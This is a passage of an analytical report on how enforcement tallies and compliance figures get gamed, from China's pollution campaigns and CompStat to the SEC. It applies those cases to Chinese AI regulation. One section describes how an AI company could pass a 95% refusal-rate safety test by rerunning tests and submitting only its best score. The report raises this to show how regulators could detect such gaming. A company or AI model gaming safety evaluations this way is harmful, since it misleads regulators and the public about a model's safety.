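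There are three reasons for caution. A narrower gap between powerful and ordinary firms doesn't show how much total pollution fell, since the gap can also close if ordinary firms get worse. Shen and colleagues also had no group of uninspected firms to compare over time, so other changes in those years, such as the national anticorruption campaign, might explain part of the result. They rejected such a comparison partly because inspectors covered whole provinces at once, which would have made it impossible to compare firms within a province. Finally, they treat 2018 as a year between two waves, but Karplus and Wu report in their earlier version that inspectors returned that year for a "look back" at the problems they had found. Compliance in 2018 may therefore reflect the inspectors' presence as well as firms' expectation of inspection.

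Shen and colleagues' results are compatible with Karplus and Wu's. A power plant's emissions could return to their old level while the city's largest firms stopped being worse than other firms. Most of Karplus and Wu's follow-up period came before the government announced, in December 2017, that the inspections would recur. Karplus and Wu note that firms may respond differently once a campaign is repeated.

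Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Campaign-Style Enforcement and Regulatory Compliance*, studied China's drive to save energy and cut emissions under its 11th Five-Year Plan (2006 to 2010). They concluded that a campaign can improve compliance if it gives local officials incentives and sets up a clear hierarchy of authority. *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, a commentary on their article, agrees that extra resources and the threat of punishment change how officials weigh their own risks, but adds that success varied widely between provinces. Some firms probably also manipulated the figures they reported during the plan, so reported compliance with its targets is a weaker measure than direct air quality readings.

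*Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* (Dong, Ran and colleagues, 2024) examines "administrative talks" held between 2014 and 2016, in which environmental officials summoned local leaders to answer for poor results. It finds that the effect on compliance can last beyond the short term when the central government has both formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (actual control over what happens). The talks worked better with local officials who were older, better educated or longer in post. The finding about authority fits the power plants, where the relapse came fastest once central control had gone and the remaining supervisor had little real authority.

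| Study | Enforcement | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karplus and Wu | Central inspections, 2015–2017 | Sulphur dioxide near coal plants, week by week | Fell during inspections, then returned to its earlier level |
| Shen and colleagues | The same inspections and the threat of more | Yearly breaches of emission limits, compared between firms | Powerful firms no longer clearly worse by 2018 |
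| Liu and colleagues | Energy and emissions drive, 2006–2010 | Compliance with national policy | Can improve, under certain conditions |
| Dong and colleagues | Summonses of local leaders, 2014–2016 | Regulatory compliance | Can last beyond the short term |

The more favourable studies all measured some form of compliance, while the one that measured air quality found no lasting change. Four studies are too few to establish a pattern, but *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China* (van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) adds evidence for one. As the central government took more control of pollution law, enforcement became stricter and more frequent, but pollution fell only slightly. Richer and more urban areas also had much more enforcement than inland ones. A national enforcement tally would have risen over this period and misled readers about both the size and the spread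 of the benefits.

### Firms that already complied

Campaigns can also cut pollution by methods that cause other harm. In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, a book on China's factory shutdowns, van der Kamp asks why the government closes polluters that comply with the standards along with those that don't. She calls this "blunt force regulation". Typically, higher authorities send local officials a list of firms to close or shrink by a deadline, or order a whole area to stop production to clear the sky. In her assessment, such measures improved the air in almost all Chinese cities but did immense social and economic damage. She argues that their main purpose is to frighten local officials into obeying central orders, and that they are a sign of weak control over the bureaucracy.

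In Goron's interview *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), van der Kamp describes a government that promised to reward firms for complying with its standards and then closed greener firms as well as heavy polluters. Local regulators largely sympathised with the owners, and one thought that firms would comply more if they had time to adjust to new standards. Van der Kamp found in her data that officials used shutdowns and ordinary standards-based regulation with similar intensity across the country, and she thinks the shutdowns undermine the regulation. A factory owner has less reason to buy cleaner equipment if the next campaign will close the factory anyway.

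A tally of closed factories doesn't show this cost. Officials have another reason to like blanket closures. One told van der Kamp that when monitoring catches a single polluter, investigators ask which official failed to stop it earlier, a question nobody has to ask when the government closes every factory. The same could happen with AI. If a platform under pressure deleted every companion bot it hosted, it would report a very large number of deletions, and nobody would find out which bots had been dangerous or why its moderators had missed them.

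### The app-privacy campaigns

The closest digital precedent for the AI campaigns is a series targeting mobile apps that collect too much personal data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), working with the CAC and two other agencies, launched these campaigns in October 2019, August 2020, July 2021 and February 2023. Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* that by June 2022 the ministry had reviewed over 3.22 million apps and at least 3,000 had disappeared from the app stores as a result.

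That is roughly one removal for every thousand reviews. The low rate could mean that most apps followed the rules, that the reviews were shallow, or that owners corrected their apps in time. Corrections must explain at least part of it, because removal was the final step of the process. Every month or two, officials or their contractors tested a selection of apps, usually popular ones. If an app failed, the agencies named it in a public bulletin and typically gave its owner five working days to correct it. They then tested the new version and told the stores to remove the app only if it failed again. A campaign that succeeded in getting apps corrected could therefore produce hardly any removals.

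In autumn 2023, Jing and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who had worked on the campaigns from the companies' side, to find out what the campaigns had changed. Six felt that there were fewer privacy-invading apps than before. One, who had earlier helped to build a flashlight app that read users' calendars and signed them up for charges they had not authorised, thought users could now feel safer. Jing and colleagues also cite outside reports and academic work that found fewer apps collecting device identifiers, and more apps asking for consent, since the campaigns began.

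The engineers were less impressed by the consistency of the reviews. Eight had sent the same app to several stores and received conflicting reports, because each store had its own tools and reading of the rules. Five said an app that had passed could fail later because the criteria had changed. In one case, Bluetooth information began to count as personal data within a month. Developers can also update some features without resubmitting them to the store. One security tester concluded that compliance holds only at the time of the test.

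Six engineers worried that some privacy-invading apps were evading the reviews, and one thought evasion was widespread. If they are right, the ministry might mistake better evasion for better behaviour. The engineers could not say how common evasion was, and 18 interviews could not have settled it. Jing and colleagues recruited most of the interviewees from online groups about privacy compliance, so the sample probably leaves out the developers who cared least about the rules. It also includes no regulators or app stores. The interviews are better evidence of how people inside companies experienced the campaigns than of how much data apps now collect.

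The app campaigns did become regular. Four rounds in four years, with tests every month or two in between, are closer to routine supervision than to the long weak periods that van Rooij describes. Some engineers said that attitudes had changed too, and one recalled colleagues who had resisted privacy work because it meant extra effort but later accepted it as part of the job. The agencies also began to test the ready-made software components that many apps share and to report faults to the suppliers, which can correct a fault in many apps at once. A tally of apps dealt with would not reflect this wider effect, since a single report to a supplier adds little to the total compared with hundreds of warnings to individual developers.

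### Are the AI campaigns one-off or regularised?

The AI campaigns look regularised in their timing, since the second began a year after the first and both belong to the long-running Qinglang series. An AI company in China could reasonably expect a third in 2027. But two rounds are a short history, and regular timing isn't enough to keep safeguards in place. A company will maintain a safeguard between rounds only if it thinks the next round will cover the same subject and check it.

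The campaigns are most likely to have had a lasting effect on the labelling of AI-generated content. Both campaigns targeted missing labels, and the CAC also acted against unlabelled content between them, in early 2026. Other targets changed more from one campaign to the next. If firms respond because they expect another inspection, labelling should have held up better between the campaigns than safeguards that the CAC checked only once.

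The CAC changed its targets between the two years, so the fourfold rise in the first-phase count of products is weak evidence of a relapse. For the same reason, a fall would have been weak evidence of reform.

Better evidence would come from testing randomly chosen AI products at fixed intervals, from before a campaign until well after it. Suppose that 20% of chatbots fail a safety test before a campaign and 8% fail during it. If the failure rate is back at 20% six months later, the campaign had a temporary effect. If it stays near 10% until the next round, firms are probably behaving as Shen and colleagues predict. A steady decline from 20% to 10%, with no dip during the campaign, would suggest another cause, such as better underlying models. Karplus and Wu's results imply that testing should continue for at least nine months, because a study that stopped after eight weeks might have found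 some of the improvement still in place.

A comparison group would also help measure a campaign's effect, but the CAC starts its AI campaigns nationwide at once. It could instead begin with some platforms and add others in random order over several months. Staggering the start by province would work less well because the large platforms have users everywhere. Firms still waiting their turn might clean up early, as some cities did before environmental inspectors reached them, which would make the comparison understate the campaign's effect.

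The easiest follow-up would be to recheck the products that the CAC has already dealt with, since its offices presumably have the list. Six months later, an inspector could record which of the 14,000 were still offline, which were running with the fault corrected, and which had returned under a new name. The experience with scrubbers suggests starting with the safeguards that cost money to run. An automatic label costs almost nothing to keep, but staff who review flagged conversations cost money every day, and a company under less scrutiny has a reason to let them go.

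## How have police statistics been gamed?

The results of a follow-up inspection are trustworthy only if the people who record them have no stake in the outcome. Gaming is when officials whose careers depend on a number improve it without improving what it is meant to measure, which they can often do. Police forces are useful for studying gaming because they publish counts of both harm, such as burglaries, and their own activity, such as arrests. Researchers have looked for gaming in both.

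Two principles from the mid-1970s describe the general problem. Campbell's law, which the American social psychologist Donald Campbell stated in 1976, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, which comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's writing on monetary policy, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

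In Campbell's version, the number becomes less accurate and the work itself gets worse. One of his examples involves both. Some American police forces were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed. These confessions raised the solution rate, and the police no longer had a reason to look for the real culprits in the burglaries he hadn't committed.

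### CompStat and the ways to lower a crime count

The New York Police Department introduced its management system CompStat in 1994, under Commissioner William Bratton. Analysts mapped recent crimes by computer, and senior officers questioned precinct commanders about the figures for their areas at regular meetings. The meetings were often combative, and commanders with bad figures feared for their posts. The meetings concentrated on index crimes, the serious offences in the FBI's national statistics, such as murder, rape, robbery, burglary and car theft. Many other police agencies adopted the system. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) cites a 2011 survey in which 79% of the 166 agencies that replied were using it.

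A commander can lower the count of index crimes without preventing any. One way is to record an offence as a less serious one. A retired New York officer told Eterno and colleagues about a clear robbery that was recorded as a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours. Others described burglaries recorded as trespasses and thefts recorded as "lost property". Another way is to discourage victims from reporting. Officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly taped supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come to the station house. The department's own investigators later confirmed a deliberate effort to under-report crime in his precinct, according to Allinson's (2012) review of Eterno and Silverman's book *The Crime Numbers Game*. Police can also declare a case unfounded, meaning they have concluded that the reported crime never happened.

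Downgrading crimes can harm victims as well as distort statistics. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes a series of sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood in 2002 that police recorded as criminal trespass and other misdemeanours. The attacker became bolder over two months, and nobody noticed the pattern until he confessed and a detective reviewed the precinct's complaints.

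### What retired officers reported

In 2008, John Eterno, a retired New York police captain turned criminologist, and Eli Silverman mailed questionnaires to about 1,200 retired commanders, and about 490 (roughly 41%) replied. Of 309 commanders who had served under CompStat, 157 knew of crime reports that someone had changed. Because a change can be a legitimate correction, Eterno and Silverman also asked whether the changes were ethical. About 78% of the 160 who answered thought that at least some were not.

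An article from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, points out several weaknesses in Eterno and Silverman's survey. The researchers didn't ask whether respondents had seen the changes themselves or only heard about them, so many commanders could have had the same few scandals in mind. The captains' union, which had its own quarrels with CompStat, paid for the survey. Resentment of senior management may also have influenced the answers, according to the article.

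The later paper addressed some of these objections. In 2012, Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks, received 1,962 replies (48%) and analysed 1,770 of them. The researchers asked whether the officers personally knew of reports that had been changed to make the figures look better. They told officers who had retired in 1994 or later to answer only about the years from 1994 onwards.

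| Year of retirement | Officers in the sample | Knew of changed reports | Average pressure to downgrade index crimes (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 484 | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 1994–2001 | 415 | 34.5% | 4.2 |
| 2002–2012 | 871 | 55.5% | 5.6 |

Almost a third of the officers who left before CompStat knew of altered reports, so downgrading didn't begin with it. The increase was small during CompStat's first eight years and large afterward. Eterno and colleagues suggest that once crime had fallen a long way, further reductions became harder, so commanders turned to changing the numbers.

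Part of the later increase probably comes simply from longer service under CompStat. An officer who retired in 1996 had about two years of CompStat to report on, while one who retired in 2010 had sixteen, and so had more chances to learn of at least one altered report. This can't explain the difference between the first group and the last, because officers who retired before 1994 were answering about their whole careers. But they were also recalling events from at least twenty years earlier.

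The survey has other limits. Eterno and colleagues concede that "personal knowledge" could include things officers had heard from someone else. The sample came from a register of retirees who had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, which may have made it friendlier to the department than most, though officers with a grievance may also have been keener to reply. Most importantly, the survey measured how many officers knew of altered reports, not how many reports were altered. Because "five or more" was a single answer, it didn't distinguish an officer who knew of five cases from one who knew of five hundred.

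### Why honest officers might do it too

Eckhouse offers an explanation that doesn't require dishonest officers. In her formal model, a supervisor sets the probability *m* of checking an officer's work. The officer can shirk, do guaranteed work that brings a quick and visible result, such as a drug arrest, or take on a long-term project, such as investigating a criminal network. The project succeeds with probability *p*. A supervisor who checks can't tell a stalled investigation from shirking, so the officer pays the same penalty, *z*, for either. If *s*, *g* and *l* are the officer's payoffs from shirking, guaranteed work and the long-term project when nobody checks, the expected payoffs with checks are:

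- shirking: *s* − *mz*
- guaranteed work: *g*
- long-term project: *l* − (1 − *p*)*mz*

More checking makes both shirking and the long-term project less attractive, but it doesn't change the payoff from guaranteed work. The officer will prefer the project to guaranteed work only if *l* − *g* is greater than (1 − *p*)*mz*. The table shows an invented example with *s* = 11, *l* = 10, *g* = 8, *p* = 50% and *z* = 10.

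| Chance of a check | Shirking | Long-term project | Guaranteed work | The officer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 10 | 8 | Shirking |
| 30% | 8 | 8.5 | 8 | Long-term project |
| 60% | 5 | 7 | 8 | Guaranteed work |

Some checking moves this officer from idleness to the useful project, and more checking moves the officer on to easy arrests. If the project had only a 20% chance of success, no amount of checking would make it the best choice, and the officer would go straight from idleness to guaranteed work such as easy arrests. Eckhouse treats changing a report as guaranteed work too, because it reliably improves the figures before the next meeting, while any scandal usually comes much later.

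To test the model, Eckhouse needed a sign of manipulation that would show up in national data, which normally contain only the altered records. She used the number of rape reports that police had declared unfounded, which the FBI collects. The mistaken belief that women often invent rape reports gives police an excuse for dismissing these reports that they lack for other crimes. She followed 47 large American police departments from 1990 to 2013 and compared each one before and after it adopted CompStat or a similar system, adjusting for changes that affected all cities in a given year.

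After adoption, the share of rapes declared unfounded rose by about 1.9 percentage points, an increase of about 28% over the average of 6.8%. Better record-keeping might have had the same effect, but it should also have raised the shares of murders and car thefts declared unfounded, and Eckhouse found no significant change in either. The test can't rule out that departments began to examine rape reports in particular more closely. It also misses every other form of manipulation, so Eckhouse regards her estimate as a minimum.

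Minor arrests also rose, by at least 3,500 a year per city, or about 12% of the typical number. Recorded serious crime didn't fall, though under-recording would have made it appear to. This is fairly strong evidence that CompStat did not reduce serious crime in these cities, unless it also made victims more willing to report crimes.

### Did crime in New York really fall?

CompStat's defenders point out that crime in New York also fell sharply by measures that are hard to manipulate. Homicides fell by 77%, according to the Manhattan Institute's article. Eckhouse cites a magazine investigation which found that Chicago police had recorded some suspicious deaths as "noncriminal death investigations", including that of a woman who appeared to have been tied to a chair and gagged, so the article goes too far in contending that nobody has ever suggested that police could hide homicides. But hiding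 more than a handful of bodies would be very difficult.

In a newspaper article quoted by the sociology website The Society Pages (2010), Bratton compared crimes that are hard to downgrade with crimes that are easy to downgrade. Car theft had fallen by 90% since 1993. Owners need an accurate police report to claim on their insurance, so police have little room to alter the figures. Grand larceny, which an officer can downgrade by lowering the value of the stolen goods, had fallen by only about 55%. If downgrading had produced the fall in crime, grand larceny should have fallen most. Inflation weakens this comparison because it pushes more thefts over the fixed $1,000 threshold for grand larceny each year, so grand larceny would probably have fallen more slowly even with some downgrading.

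The best evidence comes from the criminologist Franklin Zimring, who compared police counts of homicide, robbery, burglary and car theft with insurance claims, health statistics and victim surveys, which ask a sample of people about crimes they suffered, reported or not. According to Allinson, Zimring found strong correlations. He accepted that there was some downgrading, as in every force he knew of, but thought it too small to discredit the trend. According to the Manhattan Institute's article, two federal statisticians found in 2003 that the national victim survey agreed more closely with New York's police figures after CompStat began than before.

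Eterno and Silverman questioned how independent these series were. They argued that police could influence the medical examiner, who supplies the health data on homicide. They also said that from 1999 police had questioned car theft victims at length and made them return to the scene, which discouraged many from filing insurance claims.

They had a stronger case on assault, which was not among Zimring's four crimes. Police figures showed assaults falling by nearly 50% between 1999 and 2006, while emergency-room visits for assault rose by 90%, from 25,181 to 47,779. The hospital figures probably missed many victims, since they include only 224 visits for gun assaults in 1999, a year when New York had more than 600 murders, most of them shootings. Hospital admissions for assault rose by only 15%, which also suggests that much of the rise in visits was not caused by more violence. Still, neither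 hospital series supports the claim that assaults nearly halved.

Both sides of the dispute agree that serious crime in New York fell a great deal. Gaming probably couldn't have produced most of that fall. If police recorded every serious crime at the start and hid one in four at the end, a reported fall of 77% would be a true fall of about 69%. But the same amount of hiding would turn a true rise of 20% into a reported fall of 10%. Gaming can therefore badly mislead people about the modest year-to-year changes on which commanders are judged, even if it barely affects a very large long-term trend.

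We can learn more from the independent measures than from the argument about motive. The Manhattan Institute's article notes that the department had confirmed only 11 cases of intentional misreporting since 2002, and that its auditors found 1.5% of reports misclassified in 2009, down from 4.4% in 2000. But those audits began with written reports, so they could miss a victim whom an officer had persuaded not to make one, and knowing how many officers cheated would not show how far the total was wrong. Comparing police figures with an independent series shows the size of the gap, whether it came from fraud, laziness or honest uncertainty about the value of a stolen bicycle. The comparison doesn't show that CompStat caused the fall in crime, and Eckhouse's results from other cities suggest caution about that claim.

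### Checking the records in England and Washington

An audit can find missing crimes if it starts from what the public told the police. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales sampled reports from the public to all 43 forces and checked whether the police had recorded a crime. It estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. The share was about a third for violent offences and about a quarter for sexual offences.

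In later checks, the inspectorate found that forces were recording over 90% of reported crime. Recorded violence rose steeply, while the national victim survey showed no comparable rise. Much of the increase came from police recording more of what victims told them, but someone who looked only at the police figures would have concluded that the country was becoming much more violent.

Washington, D.C., has had two disputes about downgrading, more than fifty years apart. President Nixon had promised to make the city a model of law enforcement, and Jerry Wilson, who became police chief in August 1969, reportedly threatened to replace commanders who couldn't reduce crime. The FBI's index then counted a theft only if it was worth $50 or more. A journalist found thefts that police had valued at about $49 although insurers had paid the victims several hundred dollars more. A few such cases could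 have been ordinary mistakes, so Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, looked for a change in the overall pattern.

In large American cities, the share of thefts worth $50 or more had generally been rising, as expected with inflation. Washington followed this trend until 1969, but its share fell sharply in 1970. Before Wilson's appointment, the monthly numbers of large and small thefts had risen and fallen together, and afterwards this relationship almost disappeared. The police said they had begun adding petty thefts, previously kept in separate complaint books, to the central statistics. When Seidman and Couzens excluded thefts worth less than $5, they found much the same pattern. They concluded that police were downgrading more larcenies, and probably more burglaries, but their method couldn't show whether the same was true of robberies. The method required only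 two categories that should move together and a date on which the pressure increased, so they could use it without access to case files.

The recent dispute began in August 2025, when President Trump took control of the city's police for a month to fight crime that local officials said was already falling. Staff of the Republican-led House Oversight Committee accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressuring commanders to manipulate crime figures. The accusation drew on eight interviews with commanders, according to the committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report*. Smith announced her resignation in December.

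Washington's inspector general also reported a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls between 2015 and 2025, though the report did not indicate fraud or intent (Fields, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). The police department had closed the independent unit that checked crime reports in 2013. Of 107 rejected reports that the inspectors examined, supervisors had sent back 66 because the narrative was blank or insufficient, according to The Washington Informer.

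NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* notes that the inspectors examined the department's quality controls, not the accuracy of its figures, so they did not determine how many crimes the figures had missed. Homicides are hard to conceal and had also been falling, which is some evidence that the decline in crime was real.

The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, including a new independent review function. But it refused to include emergency-call data in that review, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General (2026), in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*. Without the calls, reviewers can correct a report that misdescribes a robbery, but they are unlikely to discover a robbery that no officer wrote up. The English inspectors found their missing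 crimes by comparing calls with crime reports.

### Counts of harm and counts of activity

Police statistics can be too low or too high, depending on what they count. Officials who must show that harm is falling are tempted to record less of it, while those who must show that they are working hard are tempted to record more activity and to choose the work that adds to the count fastest. Eckhouse found signs of both in the same departments, which declared more rapes unfounded and made more arrests for minor offences.

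The Chinese AI totals count activity, so the main temptation is to inflate them or to pursue easy cases, such as trivial bots that a platform can delete by the thousand. An investigation into one companion chatbot that encourages self-harm might take months and add nothing to the total if it stalls, like the long-term project in Eckhouse's model. If the model applies here, closer monitoring by numbers would make the problem worse.

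This kind of gaming is harder to detect than downgrading because every entry in the tally can be true. An auditor who compares calls with records can find a burglary that an officer wrote up as a trespass, but would find nothing false in the record of a drug possession arrest or the deletion of a trivial bot. The auditor would need to know which dangerous products officials had passed over, and random testing could reveal them.

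AI companies that report safety incidents face the opposite pressure, because every incident counts against them. They could use the same methods as a police precinct, such as classifying a dangerous answer as a user's mistake, making the complaint form hard to find or deciding that a complaint lacked evidence. A sudden rise in incident reports could then be good news, as it was in England when the police began to record more of the violence that victims reported.

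Publishing both removals and reported incidents doesn't cancel out the pressure to raise the first and lower the second. Even in a year when harm stayed the same, removals could rise because officials chose easy targets, and reported incidents could fall because companies recorded fewer of them. The two trends would appear to confirm each other and suggest that enforcement was working.

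## How have regulators and firms gamed compliance figures?

A regulator can inflate its tally without recording anything false, because it decides what counts as one action. The best-documented example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reports its number of enforcement actions each year and has cited the total to Congress when asking for a larger budget. Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, reviewed 9,679 actions that the SEC listed from 2000 to 2014 to find out what the totals contained.

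### Agencies that count one case several times

The SEC counts legal proceedings, and one piece of misconduct can lead to several. Velikonja called a proceeding primary if it sought a fine, an injunction or a similar order. Follow-on proceedings bar or suspend someone whom a court or agency has already sanctioned. Secondary proceedings arise because the SEC can get some orders only from a court and others only from its own judges, so it sometimes files twice against the same defendant on the same facts.

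In 2013, for example, the SEC sued an Atlanta attorney, Robert Gist, for defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million. It then filed one proceeding to bar him from the securities industry and another to suspend him from practising before the Commission. The SEC therefore counted the case as three actions and Gist as three defendants in that year's totals.

The SEC's reported total of enforcement actions rose by 50%, from 503 in 2000 to 755 in 2014, a record that the agency celebrated. Excluding follow-on and secondary proceedings, the total rose by 31%, from 388 to 507, and peaked in 2009. After Velikonja also removed contempt proceedings, which punish people for defying earlier orders, and cases against companies that had failed to file their periodic reports, the total had hardly changed since 2002.

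Removing the late-filing cases from the SEC's count is a matter of judgement, since they concern new violations and Velikonja thinks the SEC was right to pursue them. Fraudsters often push up the price of dormant companies' shares and then sell them. But these cases are very easy to win. The SEC doesn't have to prove intent, it imposes no fine, and the companies are usually empty shells that never reply. The SEC used to bring about ten such cases a year, but from 2010 it brought more than 100 a year. By 2013 they made up a fifth of all its actions.

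The SEC's figures also showed a rise in actions against broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients. The average was 89 a year between 2000 and 2009, and 121 a year from 2010 to 2014. But much of the increase consisted of follow-on proceedings, and primary actions against these firms fell between 2010 and 2014. The published numbers would have falsely reassured someone worried about lax supervision of Wall Street after the financial crisis.

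Velikonja found no evidence that the SEC split cases deliberately to raise its total. Often some defendants settle while others fight, which is a good reason to file separately. But she thinks the count influences which cases staff choose. The SEC brought two actions in 2012, 23 in 2013 and 30 in 2014 under a rule against betting on a fall in a company's shares shortly before buying them in a public offering. The agency does not have to prove intent for this offence, and it filed most of the later cases in September, the last month of its financial year.

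The SEC's enforcement director disagreed with several points in a draft of the study, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015). But about a month after the draft circulated, the agency began reporting follow-on actions separately, as Velikonja had proposed. In its latest results, for the 2025 financial year, the SEC (2026) reported 456 actions, of which 303 were stand-alone and 69 were follow-on proceedings. The other 84 were against late filers, according to Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, lawyers at Sidley Austin. They add that the total of 456 was the lowest in at least 20 years.

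The financial total shrank even more. The SEC obtained orders for $17.9 billion, but only $2.7 billion remained after it excluded judgments in a long-running $8 billion fraud case and sums that defendants had covered through orders in other courts. The agency's new leaders accused their predecessors of bringing cases to "run up numbers". They were announcing an unusually low total, so they had an interest in criticizing high ones, but the breakdown is still useful. They also promised to judge enforcement by the harm it prevents, though most of the figures they published still count actions and money. The figure closest to an outcome is the $262 million that the SEC returned to harmed investors.

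AI tallies seem at least as open to this kind of inflation, though this is inferred from the SEC's experience, not documented. In 2014 the SEC investigated John Briner, a promoter who had set up 20 supposed mining companies. It filed 20 proceedings and added 20 to its total, although a single order resolved them all. If a developer published one companion bot under 200 names and a platform deleted them all, the regulator could count 200 products as dealt with. Abandoned bots would be like the shell companies, because they are easy to find and nobody will defend them.

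Velikonja could count the SEC's cases again only because the agency publishes a list of every action. The CAC publishes no such list, so outsiders can't check how many of the 14,000 AI products in its July 2026 statement were copies of one another.

### Officials who have a limit to meet

When superiors set a numerical limit, the reported numbers may show signs of gaming. In 2004 China's central government began setting "death ceilings" for each province, annual limits on accidental deaths in several categories. Exceeding a ceiling harmed officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared provinces' reported deaths with their ceilings and found, in each category, far more totals just under the ceiling than just over it.

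If many provinces finish the year just below their ceilings for accidental deaths and almost none finish just above, some officials have probably left deaths out or moved them to another category or year. Better safety could not easily produce this pattern, because accidental deaths depend partly on luck. Suppose a province can expect 400 deaths in a year and its ceiling is also 400. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 20 in either direction, so the province should exceed its ceiling in roughly half of all years. Safety inspections can lower the expected number, but they can't reliably stop the count at 399.

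The programme may have saved lives as well. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, which Fisman and Wang took as a sign that incentives at the two levels reinforced each other. But city officials with more at stake could also have hidden more deaths. A low count one year tends to bring a lower ceiling the next, so officials might also have exaggerated deaths to keep their ceilings high, but Fisman and Wang looked for evidence of this and found none. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to imagine being the safety inspector and ask how they might manipulate the measure.

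China's air-quality targets gave cities a similar incentive to game their figures. Between 2001 and 2010, a "blue-sky day" was a day on which a city's air pollution index did not exceed 100, which for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) meant a concentration of 150 micrograms per cubic metre. The central government scored cities on their share of blue-sky days. In the late 2000s, the score rose steadily from 0 points at 30% to a maximum of 20 at 85%, so each extra blue-sky day in that range was worth about a tenth of a point, however narrowly the air had met the limit. Over the decade, cities reported 84.6% blue-sky days on average, almost exactly the share that earned full marks.

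Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained confidential daily readings for 113 cities and tested them for a break at the limit. The invented example below shows how the test works, using the number of days in each PM10 range for three cities with the same true pollution.

| Reported PM10 | Honest city | City that adjusts near misses | City that subtracts 10 from every reading |
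|---|---|---|---|
| 131–140 | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| 141–150 | 22 | 32 | 20 |
| 151–160 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| 161–170 | 18 | 18 | 16 |

In the honest city, the number of days falls smoothly as pollution rises. The second city has recorded ten days just over the limit as blue-sky days, so it has too many days just below the limit and too few just above it. The test, which the economist Justin McCrary devised in 2008, estimates the height of the distribution immediately on each side of the limit and subtracts the logarithm of the lower side from that of the upper side, ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻. With these rough ranges, the result is ln(20 ÷ 22), or about −0.1, for the honest city and ln(10 ÷ 32), or about −1.2, for the second. A large negative value is a warning sign of manipulation.

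The third city also gets about −0.1, although it turned 20 bad days into blue-sky days, twice as many as the second. Ghanem and Zhang acknowledge that their test can't detect this method but think cities were unlikely to have used methods like it.

The test flagged 61 cities for PM10, 55% of the sample. A 5% error rate would have produced only five or six flags by chance. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. There was no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue-sky. Officials had little to gain from altering those figures, so their absence from the results supports the suspicion that the PM10 figures were manipulated.

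Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities on days with similar weather. Suspicious reports were more common on days with good visibility and little wind. Without wind to clear the air, pollution was more likely to be high, and good visibility made a false report harder for residents to notice.

Cities may have been able to lower their reported PM10 levels without inventing numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings for a daily average, compared with 18 hours for the two gases, so an official could discard the worst hours of the day and blame faulty equipment.

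Ghanem and Zhang describe their results as suggestive evidence. To reach their targets, some cities temporarily closed factories or made firms burn cleaner fuel, which reduces pollution for a while. This can produce a cluster of days below the limit, but it shouldn't produce a sudden break, because no city can control its air precisely enough to end up at 149 and not 151. The number of cities flagged also depends somewhat on how the data are smoothed. A stronger test result gives more confidence that a city cheated, but it doesn't measure how much the city cheated.

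Anyone who repeats the test elsewhere should apply it to raw readings. The official index was a poor basis because the rate at which it converted concentrations into scores changed at certain points. For sulphur dioxide, a given rise in concentration added much less to the score above 100 than below it, so scores just above 100 would have been about three times as common as scores just below it even if every city had reported honestly.

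### Would the test work on AI safety scores?

AI rules have thresholds of this kind. China's 2024 security requirements for generative AI services include a test in which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. If companies submitted exact scores, a regulator could check whether many were between 95% and 96% and hardly any between 94% and 95%. It could not check this from a list of companies that had passed.

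A break at 95% would be weaker evidence than a break in air pollution figures, however, because an AI company has much more control over its score than a city has over its air. The company can improve a failing model until it passes, as the rules intend, but it can also pass without improving the model. Suppose a chatbot properly refuses 94% of such questions. On a random test of 500 questions, it has about a one in five chance of reaching 95% by luck. If the company runs five such tests and submits only the best result, its chance of passing rises to about two in three.

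Every submitted score would accurately record a real test, and the clustering test could not distinguish this company from one that had fixed its model. The regulator would need to see the results of every test the company ran, including the failures, or run its own test with questions the company hadn't seen. No evidence shows that AI companies in China have gamed their tests this way, but the arithmetic makes it possible.

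### Polluters who know when the monitor is on

Accurate readings can still mislead if the people being measured know when it will happen. Under the US Clean Air Act, many particulate monitors run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the calendar in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite images to estimate particle levels above these monitors every day, including days when they were off.

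The air was about 1.6% dirtier, on average, on the unmonitored days. A six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time, so differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap. The gap was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more public air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

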